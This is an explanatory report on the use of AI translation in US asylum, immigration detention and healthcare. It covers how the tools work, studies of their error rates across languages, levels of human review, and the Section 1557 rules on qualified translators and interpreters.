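# Human review of AI translation in asylum, detention and healthcare

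## What AI translation does in asylum, detention and healthcare

AI translation is the use of software to convert text or speech from one language to another. It includes the machine translation services that people have used on the web for some twenty years, as well as large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Immigration agencies, detention centres, aid organisations and hospitals use it with people who do not share their language, for example to put a notice into Spanish, read a complaint in Pashto or ask a patient where it hurts. In these settings, one wrong word can lead to a deportation or a wrong dose. This risk has led to debate over human review, in which a person checks the translation before anyone relies on it, and over how strong that check has to be.

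*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026), a law review article on speakers of Indigenous languages who seek asylum in the United States, defines an interpreter as someone who converts speech or signs and a translator as someone who converts writing. A phone app does both, so "AI translation" here covers both, and "interpreting" means converting speech in real time.

US law describes people who face a language barrier as having limited English proficiency (LEP). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs immigration detention, applies the term in its *National Detention Standards* (2025) to detainees who do not speak English as their primary language and have limited ability to read, speak, write or understand it. Statisticians use a rougher test. The Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024* counts everyone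 aged five or over who speaks another language at home and rates their own spoken English below "very well". According to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 74.2 million people in the US spoke another language at home in 2025 and 63.1% of them rated their English "very well", which leaves about 27 million who did not.

### How the software works

Developers train translation software on very large collections of text, much of it sentences paired with their translations. The software splits a new sentence into words and fragments of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding words, so that "bank" near "river" ends up with different values from "bank" near "loan". It then builds the translation one fragment at a time, calculating which fragment is most probable given the source sentence and the fragments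 already in place. Large language models work in much the same way, though most of their training text does not come in pairs. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that they now equal or beat specialised translation models on written text. Because each step favours a probable fragment, the translation tends to read smoothly whether or not it is right.

Translating speech takes more steps than translating text. In the method that *MCAT* (2025) describes, speech recognition first turns the sound into text, which software then translates. For a spoken reply, a synthetic voice reads the translation aloud. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) notes that such systems remain in wide use because developers can build and replace each part separately. However, an error in one step carries into the next. If speech recognition produces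 "fifteen" when the speaker said "fifty", even a correct translation of that text will give the wrong number.

Newer systems translate speech without first transcribing it. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares four systems, old and new. On translation into English, a speech-based language model scored 0.880 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, while two systems that transcribe first scored 0.861 and 0.852. The gap in how natural the voices sounded was far wider on translation out of English, where the same model scored 4.32 on a 1-to-5 automatic estimate of listeners' ratings and the other two scored 2.66 and 2.41. A much better voice can therefore come with only slightly better translation, and a listener who knows only one of the languages must judge the translation mainly by the voice.

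AI translation depends on training data and tends to be weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Central Kurdish is one such language, and *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) had to assemble its own collection of English speech paired with Kurdish text before training a system. This collection helps with translating what an official says to a Kurdish speaker, but it doesn't directly help with translating a Kurdish speaker's account of persecution.

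### Two directions, and why errors stay hidden

That difference in direction matters in every institution discussed here. Each gives people information, such as a hearing notice or the dose on a medicine bottle, and receives information from them, such as an asylum account, a symptom or a complaint. One app may translate both within a minute, but errors have different consequences in each direction.

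When a nurse gives a patient information, the nurse knows what the original meant, and a translation error causes harm through what the patient does next, such as taking two tablets instead of one. Staff may discover the error then, though they can easily blame the patient's carelessness instead. When an institution takes information from someone, the English version becomes the record that officers quote and judges compare with later testimony. The original words are lost unless someone recorded them.

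Usually neither party can spot a mistake as it happens, because that requires comparing the translation with the source, and each of them understands only one of the two. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, relays a warning from Australia's accreditation body for translators and interpreters that fluent translations can contain errors that people who don't speak the source language wouldn't detect. It also describes the reported case of an Afghan woman whose asylum claim failed after software changed "I" to "we" in her testimony, a change an English-speaking officer would have no reason to suspect.

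Context occasionally reveals an error. Becker recounts a hearing in which an interpreter of Mixtec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, said "uncle" for a word that can also mean "grandfather". The applicant's lawyer knew the family history and objected on the record. The lawyer believed the judge would otherwise have refused asylum for lack of credibility. An officer meeting the applicant for the first time would not know that history.

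### One person's path

This section follows a hypothetical farmer from western Guatemala who speaks Mam, a Mayan language, and a little Spanish. Few people pass through every point below, or in this order, but at each one his words or the institution's must be translated.

At the border, an officer asks a person where he comes from and whether he is afraid to go back. The officer also records his language, and if the entry reads "Spanish", later offices may book Spanish interpreters for him. He then has papers to sign. Becker retells the case of a woman who spoke the Mayan language Jakaltek and only a few words of Spanish. In 2007, government attorneys told her to sign a document in Spanish. She signed it, unknowingly agreeing to leave the country, and officials deported her ten years later.

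At detention intake, staff ask detainees about their identity and safety and give them the facility's rules. ICE relaxed its detention standards in June 2026. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, contractors may now use AI translation for "noncritical communication", which can include exchanges at intake, conversations in the housing units and replies to grievances. El Cronista's *El ICE cambia las reglas en los centros de detención de migrantes* reports that the standards bar the tools from critical procedures and no longer require language help to be given in person or by telephone.

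The medical screening comes next, with questions about chest pain, medicines and thoughts of suicide. Homer Venters, an expert on prison healthcare, told the Associated Press that the new wording leaves it unclear whether AI may handle health assessments.

If treatment does not come, the farmer can file a grievance. *ICE's New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, quotes the passage that lets staff use AI to review a non-English grievance about "basic issues/concerns within detention". But staff who cannot read Mam can tell whether a grievance is basic only from the translation, and Venters points out that grievances often report a denial of lifesaving care. Translation is only one of the obstacles. An NPR review, *Here's how the system to report problems in ICE detention has failed* (Romo, 2026), found the grievance system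 barely operational.

The US asylum application, Form I-589, is 12 pages long, and the government requires answers in English. A volunteer, a cousin or an app may translate the applicant's account, and officials will check everything the applicant says afterwards against that translation.

Asylum seekers already in deportation proceedings make their claim to an immigration judge. Those who apply on their own initiative go first to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Applicants Must Provide Interpreters Starting Sept. 13* (2023) requires them to bring their own interpreter to the interview or risk dismissal or referral to a judge. Settle In's *Interpretation Requirements for Affirmative Asylum Applicants*, updated in March 2026, still states this rule. Under another rule, which took effect on 28 July 2026, USCIS may refer certain applications to court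 without an interview. It estimates that this could affect up to 444,724 of the 1,434,145 cases in its backlog (USCIS, 2026). In those cases, the officer cannot ask the applicant what an odd sentence meant.

Bianet's *Iraqi refugee denied Kurdish interpreter during asylum interview in Afyonkarahisar* reports the account of Saleh Omar Jalal, who asked Turkish officials for a Kurdish interpreter in May 2026 and did not get one. He says they then registered him as an Afghan.

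At the hearing, the court must provide an interpreter. For Mam, this often takes two interpreters in relay, one from Mam to Spanish and the other from Spanish to English. Many hearings are also held by video. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 1.34 million remote immigration hearings in fiscal 2025 and 0.63 million in person. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the acting head of the immigration courts has withdrawn guidance telling judges to ensure interpreting in a person's preferred language. Small differences in interpreting can decide a case. Becker reports that a Mam speaker described an injury twice with the same word, which one interpreter rendered as "heel" and another, who spoke a different variant, as "ankle". The judge took this for an inconsistency, disbelieved her and ordered her removal. Both interpreters were human, so replacing software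 with a person does not by itself remove the risk of such misunderstandings.

After release, the farmer visits a clinic. The 15-minute appointment needs translation in both directions, because the doctor has to understand the farmer's medical history and the farmer has to understand the diagnosis, the consent form and the dose.

### Levels of human review

At any of these points an institution can check an AI translation thoroughly, lightly or not at all.

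| Level | What happens | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The output goes straight to the reader or listener | Every error |
| Spot check | A reviewer examines a sample, often after use | Every error outside the sample, and some inside it |
| Reading of the output alone | Someone reads the translation without the source | Errors that make sense in the target language |
| Bilingual revision | A person competent in both languages compares translation and source line by line and corrects it | Errors that the reviewer overlooks |
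| Human translation from scratch | A translator works from the source with no AI draft | The translator's own errors |

Organisations can say that humans review their translations whether they sample a few files a month or pay for bilingual revision, so the claim means little unless they state the level of review.

Spot checks can cover very few cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the AI summaries of asylum cases generated between April and July 2026. These were summaries, not translations, but if translations were checked at the same rate, only about three in every thousand applicants' documents would be reviewed. The checks found higher error rates than the pilot had, so sampling can show managers how the tool performs, but at this rate it leaves nearly every applicant unprotected.

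A reviewer who reads only the translation catches different faults. TRT World's 2023 report *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* mentions software that turned people's names into months of the year. An English reader would probably notice a brother called September, but would miss "we" where the source had "I".

Live speech is harder to fit into the table. A conversation through an app leaves nothing to revise unless the app stores the audio or a transcript, and even then the nurse has already acted by the time a reviewer opens the file. The nearest equivalent to bilingual revision is a bilingual person who listens and interrupts, but this removes much of the saving from using the app.

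### Why institutions turn to it

Almost all immigration court cases involve people whose recorded language is not English. TRAC's *Noncitizen Access to Legal Counsel in Immigration Court Differs by Language Spoken* (2025) lists 374,507 cases completed between October 2024 and February 2025. The courts recorded English as the person's language in 10,524 of them, about 3%. Demand for language services in detention was rising even before the recent growth in arrests. ICE (2025) reported that its deportation branch used its professional language line 13% more in fiscal 2024 than the year before, and that requests for written translation and transcription rose 57%.

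Interpreters are scarce and expensive by comparison. Fewer than 30 work full time in the courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago, according to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026). Immigration agencies also report shortages, especially for rare languages. Becker found that ICE met fewer than half of its requests for Indigenous-language services in fiscal 2019, and none of the 47 for Garifuna, a language of Central America's Atlantic coast. Asylum seekers in San Francisco pay about $250 an hour for an in-person interpreter and $20 to $50 a page for certified translation, Mission Local reports. An app costs almost nothing and responds within seconds at any hour.

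The cause of the interpreter shortage is disputed. Becker cites the scholar Sonya Rao, who argues that companies and organisations often create it by refusing to pay market rates and that many Indigenous interpreters are easy to find. Austin also lists low pay among the causes in Cook County. If Rao is right, cheap software may remove the pressure to pay interpreters properly. But some languages really do have few interpreters, and these tend to be the languages with the least text for training AI. Mission Local counts 23 recognised dialects of Mam alone, and one of Becker's interviewees put the number of variants at 72.

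The case for AI translation depends on what people would have without it. The Los Angeles Times' *Study* (2024) covers research that found ICE was failing to give detainees the interpreting its own rules require. For those detainees, the realistic alternative to AI translation is no interpreting at all. Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation*, an Irish newspaper column, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places. That inference is weaker for asylum than for medicine, because a doctor can examine the patient and order a test, while an asylum officer often has only the translated account to go on.

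Vermont Public's *Lawyers raise alarm about language translation services for Vermont's detained immigrants* reports that, according to volunteer lawyers, one of the most common questions from immigrants in Vermont's prisons was what state they were in. A translation device could handle that exchange. The state's corrections commissioner said in March 2026 that the department had nine such devices for lawyers to use. Emma Matters, one of the lawyers, said she and her colleagues had not known this. The devices cannot make calls, and she thought they would probably be useless for legal work, which needs a live human interpreter.

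## How AI translation goes wrong, and how often

A translation device that is adequate for telling a detainee which state he is in may still be unsafe for explaining a dose or recording an account of persecution. Its safety depends on how often it makes critical errors, which are errors that could change a decision, a treatment or a person's safety. Researchers have measured how often these errors occur in healthcare, mostly for written instructions and mostly in widely spoken languages. For asylum, there is little evidence beyond the accounts of translators and lawyers, though these help show what kinds of mistakes occur.

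### Kinds of error

The report of names turned into months comes from a 2023 article in Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The article also describes wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. Names can be mistranslated because many are also ordinary words. Asad, for instance, is both a man's name and a month in the Afghan calendar. Pronouns get mixed up when one language makes a distinction that the other doesn't. Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, has a single word for "he" and "she", so the software must pick one in English even when the sentence doesn't show which is right.

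AI translation can reverse an instruction. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, describe a sheet that told a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine until speaking to the kidney doctor. "Hold" in hospital English means to stop taking it for now, but the Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it. Clinicians rated the error as potentially life-threatening. Negation can also be mistranslated. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, cite "every morning even if you don't have a headache", which came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning". They don't say whether the app or a human interpreter made the error.

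Dosing instructions can be mistranslated even when the numbers are correct. One of the sheets that Khoong and colleagues tested prescribed 5 mg of Valium every eight hours for muscle spasms. The Chinese version kept the dose and timing but left out the word "Valium", so the patient couldn't tell from it which drug to take.

Translation software often translates idioms word for word. In the same sheets, an instruction to return to the emergency department "if you pass out" became something like "if it happens outside" in Spanish. In Mexican Spanish, "mi jefe" (literally "my boss") can mean "my father", so a literal translation of an asylum claim could turn abuse by a father into a dispute at work. Software can also translate a doctor's typing errors as written. When "low back strain" was mistyped as "low back stain", the Spanish described a patch on the back.

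Slightly wrong translations and missing ones can both do damage. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes examples from two American police stops. In Kansas in 2017, a trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, but a federal court later ruled that he had not clearly consented and threw out the drugs the trooper had found. In Pennsylvania in 2018, the app left some of a driver's longer answers untranslated and turned another into a string of words about a bear, a girl and a suitcase.

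Invented text does more harm when it is plausible. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar et al., 2026) tested software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. In one scripted scene, a Spanish-speaking patient reported poor hearing and a ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one tool then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said.

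The software may also produce the wrong variety of a language. Volunteers who helped with *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) warned that "Farsi" covers Iranian, Afghan and Tajik varieties. A nurse who picks it from a menu for an Afghan patient may not know there is a choice to make. In the same study, the first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the software had laid out the text from left to right.

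Speech recognition can introduce errors before translation begins. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example in which speech recognition turned "Hezbollah" into "his bala". A conventional translation model kept the error in its German output, while a large language model restored the name by choosing a likelier word. That method works for a famous organisation, but in an asylum account it could replace the name of a small village with that of a better-known town.

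### Why fluent output hides errors

Some mistakes are so strange that the reader notices them. Taira and colleagues found that an Armenian translation of advice on painkillers told patients to take an "anti-tank missile", instead of ibuprofen, as needed. A patient would probably ask what that meant. Other mistakes read like something a doctor might write, such as "Keep taking the kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor", so the patient has no reason to ask.

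Context can also make a wrong translation look right. In 2017, according to rpstranslations, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the mistranslation fitted the photograph, and Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the original.

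Better software makes fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to notice because they are more likely to be smooth and plausible. A model that can repair "his bala" can also produce a fluent mistranslation. Managers at Seattle Children's Hospital chose a specialised translation model over a large language model because they feared the latter would invent things.

### Written medical translation

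Most of the measurements concern discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do when they leave hospital. Khoong and colleagues put 100 sets of these instructions, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could cause significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese. The Chinese figure amounts to about 50 sentences, so as many as half of the sets could have contained such an error.

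Taira and colleagues extended the test to seven languages, using 20 stock phrases and 20 bilingual volunteers. The Spanish translations kept the original meaning 94% of the time, but the Armenian ones only 55%. Three years later, Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese (*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, 2024). Both tools did much worse than professionals in Haitian Creole, where potentially significant errors appeared in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals'.

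The most detailed recent study is *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided 34 discharge sheets issued by a Seattle children's hospital into 148 sections. A Microsoft translation model and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then scored every translated section from 1 to 5 without being told which version they were reading. A score of 1 meant that an error could harm the patient, as when a translation left out the instruction to take rescue medicine. The researchers counted every score from 1 to 3 as "clinically impactful", including errors that would only delay care.

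| Language | AI: sections with such an error | Professional: sections | AI: whole sheets with at least one | Professional: whole sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals, and the difference for whole sheets could have been due to chance. In Somali, almost every family would have taken home a sheet with a clinically impactful error. The professionals also did poorly, with at least one such error in more than half of their Chinese sheets. This suggests either that the scoring was strict or that routine commercial translation is worse than hospitals assume.

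Large language models have done better in some tests. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real emergency sheets into Spanish. Two doctors and two certified interpreters reviewed the translations. Only one sheet was scored as substandard, by a single reviewer who disliked the word chosen for "concussion", which the team judged an acceptable regional variant. The researchers had refined their prompt on similar sheets beforehand, which a nurse in a hurry would not do.

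In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) selected 20 texts from a children's hospital and had 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate AI and professional translations into six languages. For the AI translations, they gave ChatGPT-4o a simple prompt and used its first answer. Raters scored its Bengali and Spanish translations about as highly as the professional ones. In Armenian, it scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals, and its Somali was also weak. When professional linguists corrected the AI drafts, the Armenian score rose to 3.9. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch, but Armenian drafts needed so much correction that they saved little time.

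The results for Chinese differ sharply between these studies. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of Chinese sentences correctly, and that no more than 6% of instruction sets had the potential to cause clinical harm. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 88% of Chinese sheets. The studies used different tools and different definitions of harm, and by the Seattle standard professional translators also made such errors in 59% of sheets. Comparing software with human translators in the same study is therefore safer than comparing percentages from different studies.

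The choice of tool may also matter. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short texts in September 2024. Translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese translations from Copilot and Google Translate, but none in those from ChatGPT-4. Four texts are far too few to establish that ChatGPT-4 is safe.

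Three things limit how far these results apply elsewhere. They all concern translation out of English, while an asylum account or a grievance is usually translated into English. They cover discharge instructions, not consent forms or messages sent through a hospital's patient portal. Consent forms may be harder to translate, since Khoong and colleagues found that the odds of potential harm in Spanish were about four times as high when the English was above an eighth-grade reading level. The models date from around 2024 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the best tools now probably make fewer errors than these figures suggest.

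### Languages common among refugees

Some evidence suggests that AI translation is improving in smaller languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports that the leading models preserved meaning in Haitian Creole and Tagalog about as well as in Spanish. This is encouraging compared with the 2024 results for Haitian Creole. However, the new study used formal patient education materials, which are carefully edited and follow a standard pattern, unlike a doctor's hurried note or a survivor's account of an attack.

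*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. It tested 30 languages and found that translation quality collapsed in the low-resource ones. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. This study concentrated on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because aid organisations and poorer institutions are more likely to be able to use them. A hospital that pays for a leading commercial model and a charity that runs a free one may therefore get very different translations of the same message.

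In the same study, models judged the urgency of crisis messages. Their judgements changed with the language of the message even when the situation was the same, while people's judgements stayed consistent. If an office uses software to sort complaints as well as translate them, a Pashto speaker's complaint could end up lower in the queue than an identical one in English.

None of the medical studies described here tested Dari, Pashto, Tigrinya, Rohingya or a Mayan language. The nearest result for Dari is for Farsi, where Taira and colleagues found that 67.5% of translations kept the original meaning. That figure comes from 40 judgements by two volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 81%. The software is also now several years out of date.

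A language's reputation is also an unreliable guide to how well AI will translate it. ChatGPT-4o matched the professionals in Bengali, which researchers have long treated as low-resource. Chinese has a vast amount of text but still did worse than Spanish in several studies, perhaps because its grammar differs more from that of English. An agency that wants to use a tool for Tigrinya would have to test it in Tigrinya, preferably on the kind of text the agency handles and in the direction it needs to translate.

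### Interpreting speech

Feinberg and colleagues tested Google Translate's speech mode in early 2026. They took 14 passages from recordings of real consultations and read them into a phone, hesitations included, for translation into six languages. Human interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated every version back into English so that researchers and a clinician could compare it with what the doctor had said.

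The clinician judged 28 of the app's 84 passages (33.3%) clinically wrong, compared with four of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). The app got 14.3% of passages wrong in Spanish and Vietnamese, but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, and more than half in Burmese alone. The only Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four errors, just one fewer than the app made in that language.

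The study is small, and translating everything back into English can add or hide errors. Some of its counts are also puzzling. For Burmese, it lists eight clinically wrong passages but only four linguistically wrong ones, although the clinician was supposed to review only the linguistically wrong ones. The gap is large, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

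A system built for medicine did much better in easier conditions. In *Evaluating LingualAI* (2026), Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues compared their university's app with certified interpreters in scripted English–Spanish consultations about ear, nose and throat problems. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale for preserving meaning, giving the app 4.70 and the interpreters 4.82. The scores were close enough to meet the standard the team had set in advance. This was true in both directions, so the app also translated the patients' words well.

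The app was much less fluent than the interpreters, scoring 3.72 to their 4.86, and the clinicians had less confidence in using it with patients. Their confidence seems to have tracked fluency more closely than accuracy. The test left out much of what makes speech difficult to translate, such as background noise, people talking over each other and frightened speakers restarting sentences.

### What the asylum reports can show

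The best-known figure about asylum comes from the Context article. Ariel Koren, founder of the translators' collective Respond Crisis Translation, told its reporter that one of her translators had estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. The collective's own page, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, gives the figure as a forecast about asylum decisions in general rather than an estimate from one translator's past cases. In it, the translator Muhammed Yaseen predicts that at least 40% of decisions on asylum applications would be incorrect if people relied on machine translation.

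Neither can be treated as an error rate, because nobody has published the cases, said what counted as a problem or had a second translator check them. A translator at such a collective is also more likely to see the files that went wrong, because a family with a good translation has less reason to ask for help. Respond Crisis Translation provides human translation and campaigns for it, so it has an interest in the outcome as well as unusual knowledge of the subject.

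The OECD incident database entry *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* lists coverage from five outlets. They all carried the same reporting, so they count as one source.

Context reported on a Brazilian man, whom it called Carlos, who could not read or write and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He filled in his asylum papers by talking into a tablet with a translation app. Samara Zuza, the translator who later worked with him, said that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and reversed sentences. She believes these mistakes led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. Her account is good evidence that a badly garbled AI translation reached a court, but weaker evidence about why those attempts failed, because the authorities may have had other reasons.

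The two police stops are better documented because judges could examine what had been said in both languages. When only the English version of an asylum account survives, nobody can later count the errors or prove that one of them decided the case. The lack of statistics on harm in asylum cases therefore doesn't mean that harm is rare.

Carlos left detention in May 2020, and the article appeared in September 2023. The specialised tools and the language models have improved greatly since then. The 2023 reports are still useful for deciding which mistakes to test for, but not for estimating how often a current model would confuse a name with a month.

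### How often people get it wrong

Human interpreters make many errors too. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review, summarises a 2012 study of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's emergency department in Massachusetts. In visits with professional interpreters, 12% of the errors were clinically significant, compared with 22% with untrained interpreters, such as relatives or staff who spoke some Spanish, and 20% with no interpreter. Among professionals, the rate was 2% for those with more than 100 hours of training and 12% for those with less.

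These percentages are shares of the errors, not of everything said, so they can't be compared directly with the app's 33.3%. They also depend heavily on who judges the errors. An earlier study of 13 recorded visits, described in *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, found that 63% of interpreters' errors had potential clinical consequences. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* puts the figure at about half. Some errors from the 13 visits were as alarming as those made by machines. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears.

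Using AI alongside an interpreter does not necessarily correct the interpreter's mistakes. Rabotin and colleagues scripted 20 interpreter errors into simulated consultations, and of the two AI note-taking tools they tested, one copied 11 errors into the medical record and the other 12. Of the ten errors that misrepresented what the patient had said, one tool copied eight and the other copied all ten. Occasionally a tool recovered the patient's original Spanish statement, including a mention of wheezing that the interpreter had omitted. Software that processes both languages could therefore in principle check the interpreter, but these tools did not do so reliably.

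For written Spanish, a good AI translation is now close to routine professional work and probably better than an untrained relative's. The tool tested in Seattle was far worse than a professional at translating Somali. None of these studies compared an app with the help many people get from someone such as a cousin, a cellmate or a bilingual guard.

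## Which rules already require a human reviewer

A US federal regulation requires a qualified person to check many AI translations in healthcare. US immigration agencies have no rule as explicit, but people who submit foreign-language documents to them must include a certificate from a competent translator. European asylum law guarantees an interpreter at the interview, but it is unclear whether the EU's new AI law will require anyone to check translated documents.

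### The healthcare rule

The US regulation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 bans discrimination in healthcare, including by national origin, which its regulations treat as including limited English proficiency. Under the text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, current to 20 July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a provider's machine translation if any one of three conditions applies.

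One condition is that the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care. This depends on what the patient could lose, however simple the wording. "Reply by 3 May or your insurance ends" is easy to translate, but a wrong date could leave a family without cover. Consent forms and notices refusing treatment would normally meet this condition too.

Human review is also required when accuracy is essential. The regulation gives no examples, so providers must judge for themselves what qualifies, but a dose, an allergy warning or advice on when to return to hospital almost certainly would. The discharge sheet whose Chinese version left out the word "Valium" clearly needed review on this ground.

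The remaining condition is that the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Phrases such as "hold" a medicine and "if you pass out" would qualify, though a nurse might consider them plain English. Staff can't tell whether a patient's message in Somali contains idioms until someone who knows the language reads it, so a cautious provider would send all such messages for review.

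Nearly all clinical texts meet at least one of the three conditions, though visiting hours or directions to the car park might meet none. The rule applies equally to all languages, including Spanish, where AI has done well in tests, and Somali, where it has done badly. For Spanish, this may mean that a family waits for a reviewer who changes very little. But a rule based on error rates would need figures for each tool and language, and for most languages nobody has them. Review also usually takes less time than translating from scratch.

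The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule through its civil rights office. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers, quotes the definition of a qualified translator from section 92.4 of the regulations. Such a translator:

- has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding English and at least one other language;
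- can translate effectively, accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, without changing, omitting or adding anything, and while keeping the tone and emotional level of the original;
- follows the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality.

The definition doesn't name an exam or licence. But according to the letter, providers can't rely only on an employee's own claim to speak a language, so a hospital can't assume a nurse is qualified just because they grew up speaking Vietnamese.

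The regulation doesn't define "reviewed", but bilingual revision, in which the translator checks the translation against the source, most clearly satisfies the rule. Under the regulation's definition, a qualified translator works without omissions or additions, and nobody can spot an omission without looking at the source. A hospital would therefore have a weak argument that reading only the Somali version counts as review. The regulation also sets no deadline for the review, though reviewing a translation after the patient has gone home would often be pointless.

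### Why live speech falls under a different duty

When a patient needs interpreting, section 92.201(c)(1) requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter. The definition of a qualified interpreter closely follows the one for translators, with speaking in place of writing. An app can't meet it, because it describes a person, in the room or connected remotely, who follows professional ethics. A hospital that offers only a translation app for a consultation has not met its duty, however good the app is. The patient may decline the interpreter, because the regulation doesn't require anyone to accept language help.

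Sources differ on whether the review rule also covers speech. The HHS letter describes machine translation as "text based", while *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, includes speech-based tools. Section 92.4 defines machine translation as text-based translation that sometimes has an audio option. That would cover an app that transcribes speech before translating it, but perhaps not newer systems that translate speech directly. Whichever reading is right, a reviewer can't correct a conversation before the patient hears it, so the patient's main protection is the duty to offer an interpreter.

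The same regulation also restricts informal alternatives. A provider may not make patients bring or pay for their own interpreter. It may rely on a child to interpret only in an emergency, while it looks for a qualified interpreter who will then confirm what the child passed on. It may rely on an unqualified adult in the same circumstances, or if the patient asks for that adult in private, through a qualified interpreter, and the arrangement is appropriate. When a hospital compares an app with a patient's cousin, usually neither meets the legal requirements.

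The HHS letter makes some allowance for emergencies. For example, a paramedic treating someone when no other language help is available may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified human translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. A spoken exchange can be checked only if the app keeps a recording or transcript.

The letter also goes beyond the regulation by saying that providers should warn patients of possible errors when none of the three conditions applies and nobody reviews the translation. It carelessly describes the texts exempt from review as ones that are not critical, do not need accuracy "or" do not contain complex language. Read literally, this wording would exempt a plainly worded dosing instruction, which contradicts the regulation. Providers should follow the regulation, since the letter, by its own terms, doesn't bind the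 public and only explains how HHS reads the law.

### Who must follow it

Youdelman and de Kervor conclude that Section 1557 covers virtually everyone who operates in the US health system. Their examples include hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes, insurers, state Medicaid agencies and refugee resettlement agencies such as the International Rescue Committee. The law applies to a resettlement agency's health programmes, so it would cover a translated vaccination notice but not necessarily a leaflet about finding a job.

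It is less clear whether these rules cover immigration detention clinics. The statute applies to any programme that an executive agency administers, which is broad enough to include a clinic run by ICE. HHS's regulations are narrower. They cover only organisations that receive HHS money, HHS's own health programmes and the insurance marketplaces that the Act created. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so the regulations don't appear to cover clinics it runs itself. They probably don't cover a company that ICE pays to run a clinic either, because they don't treat an ordinary government purchase of services as financial assistance.

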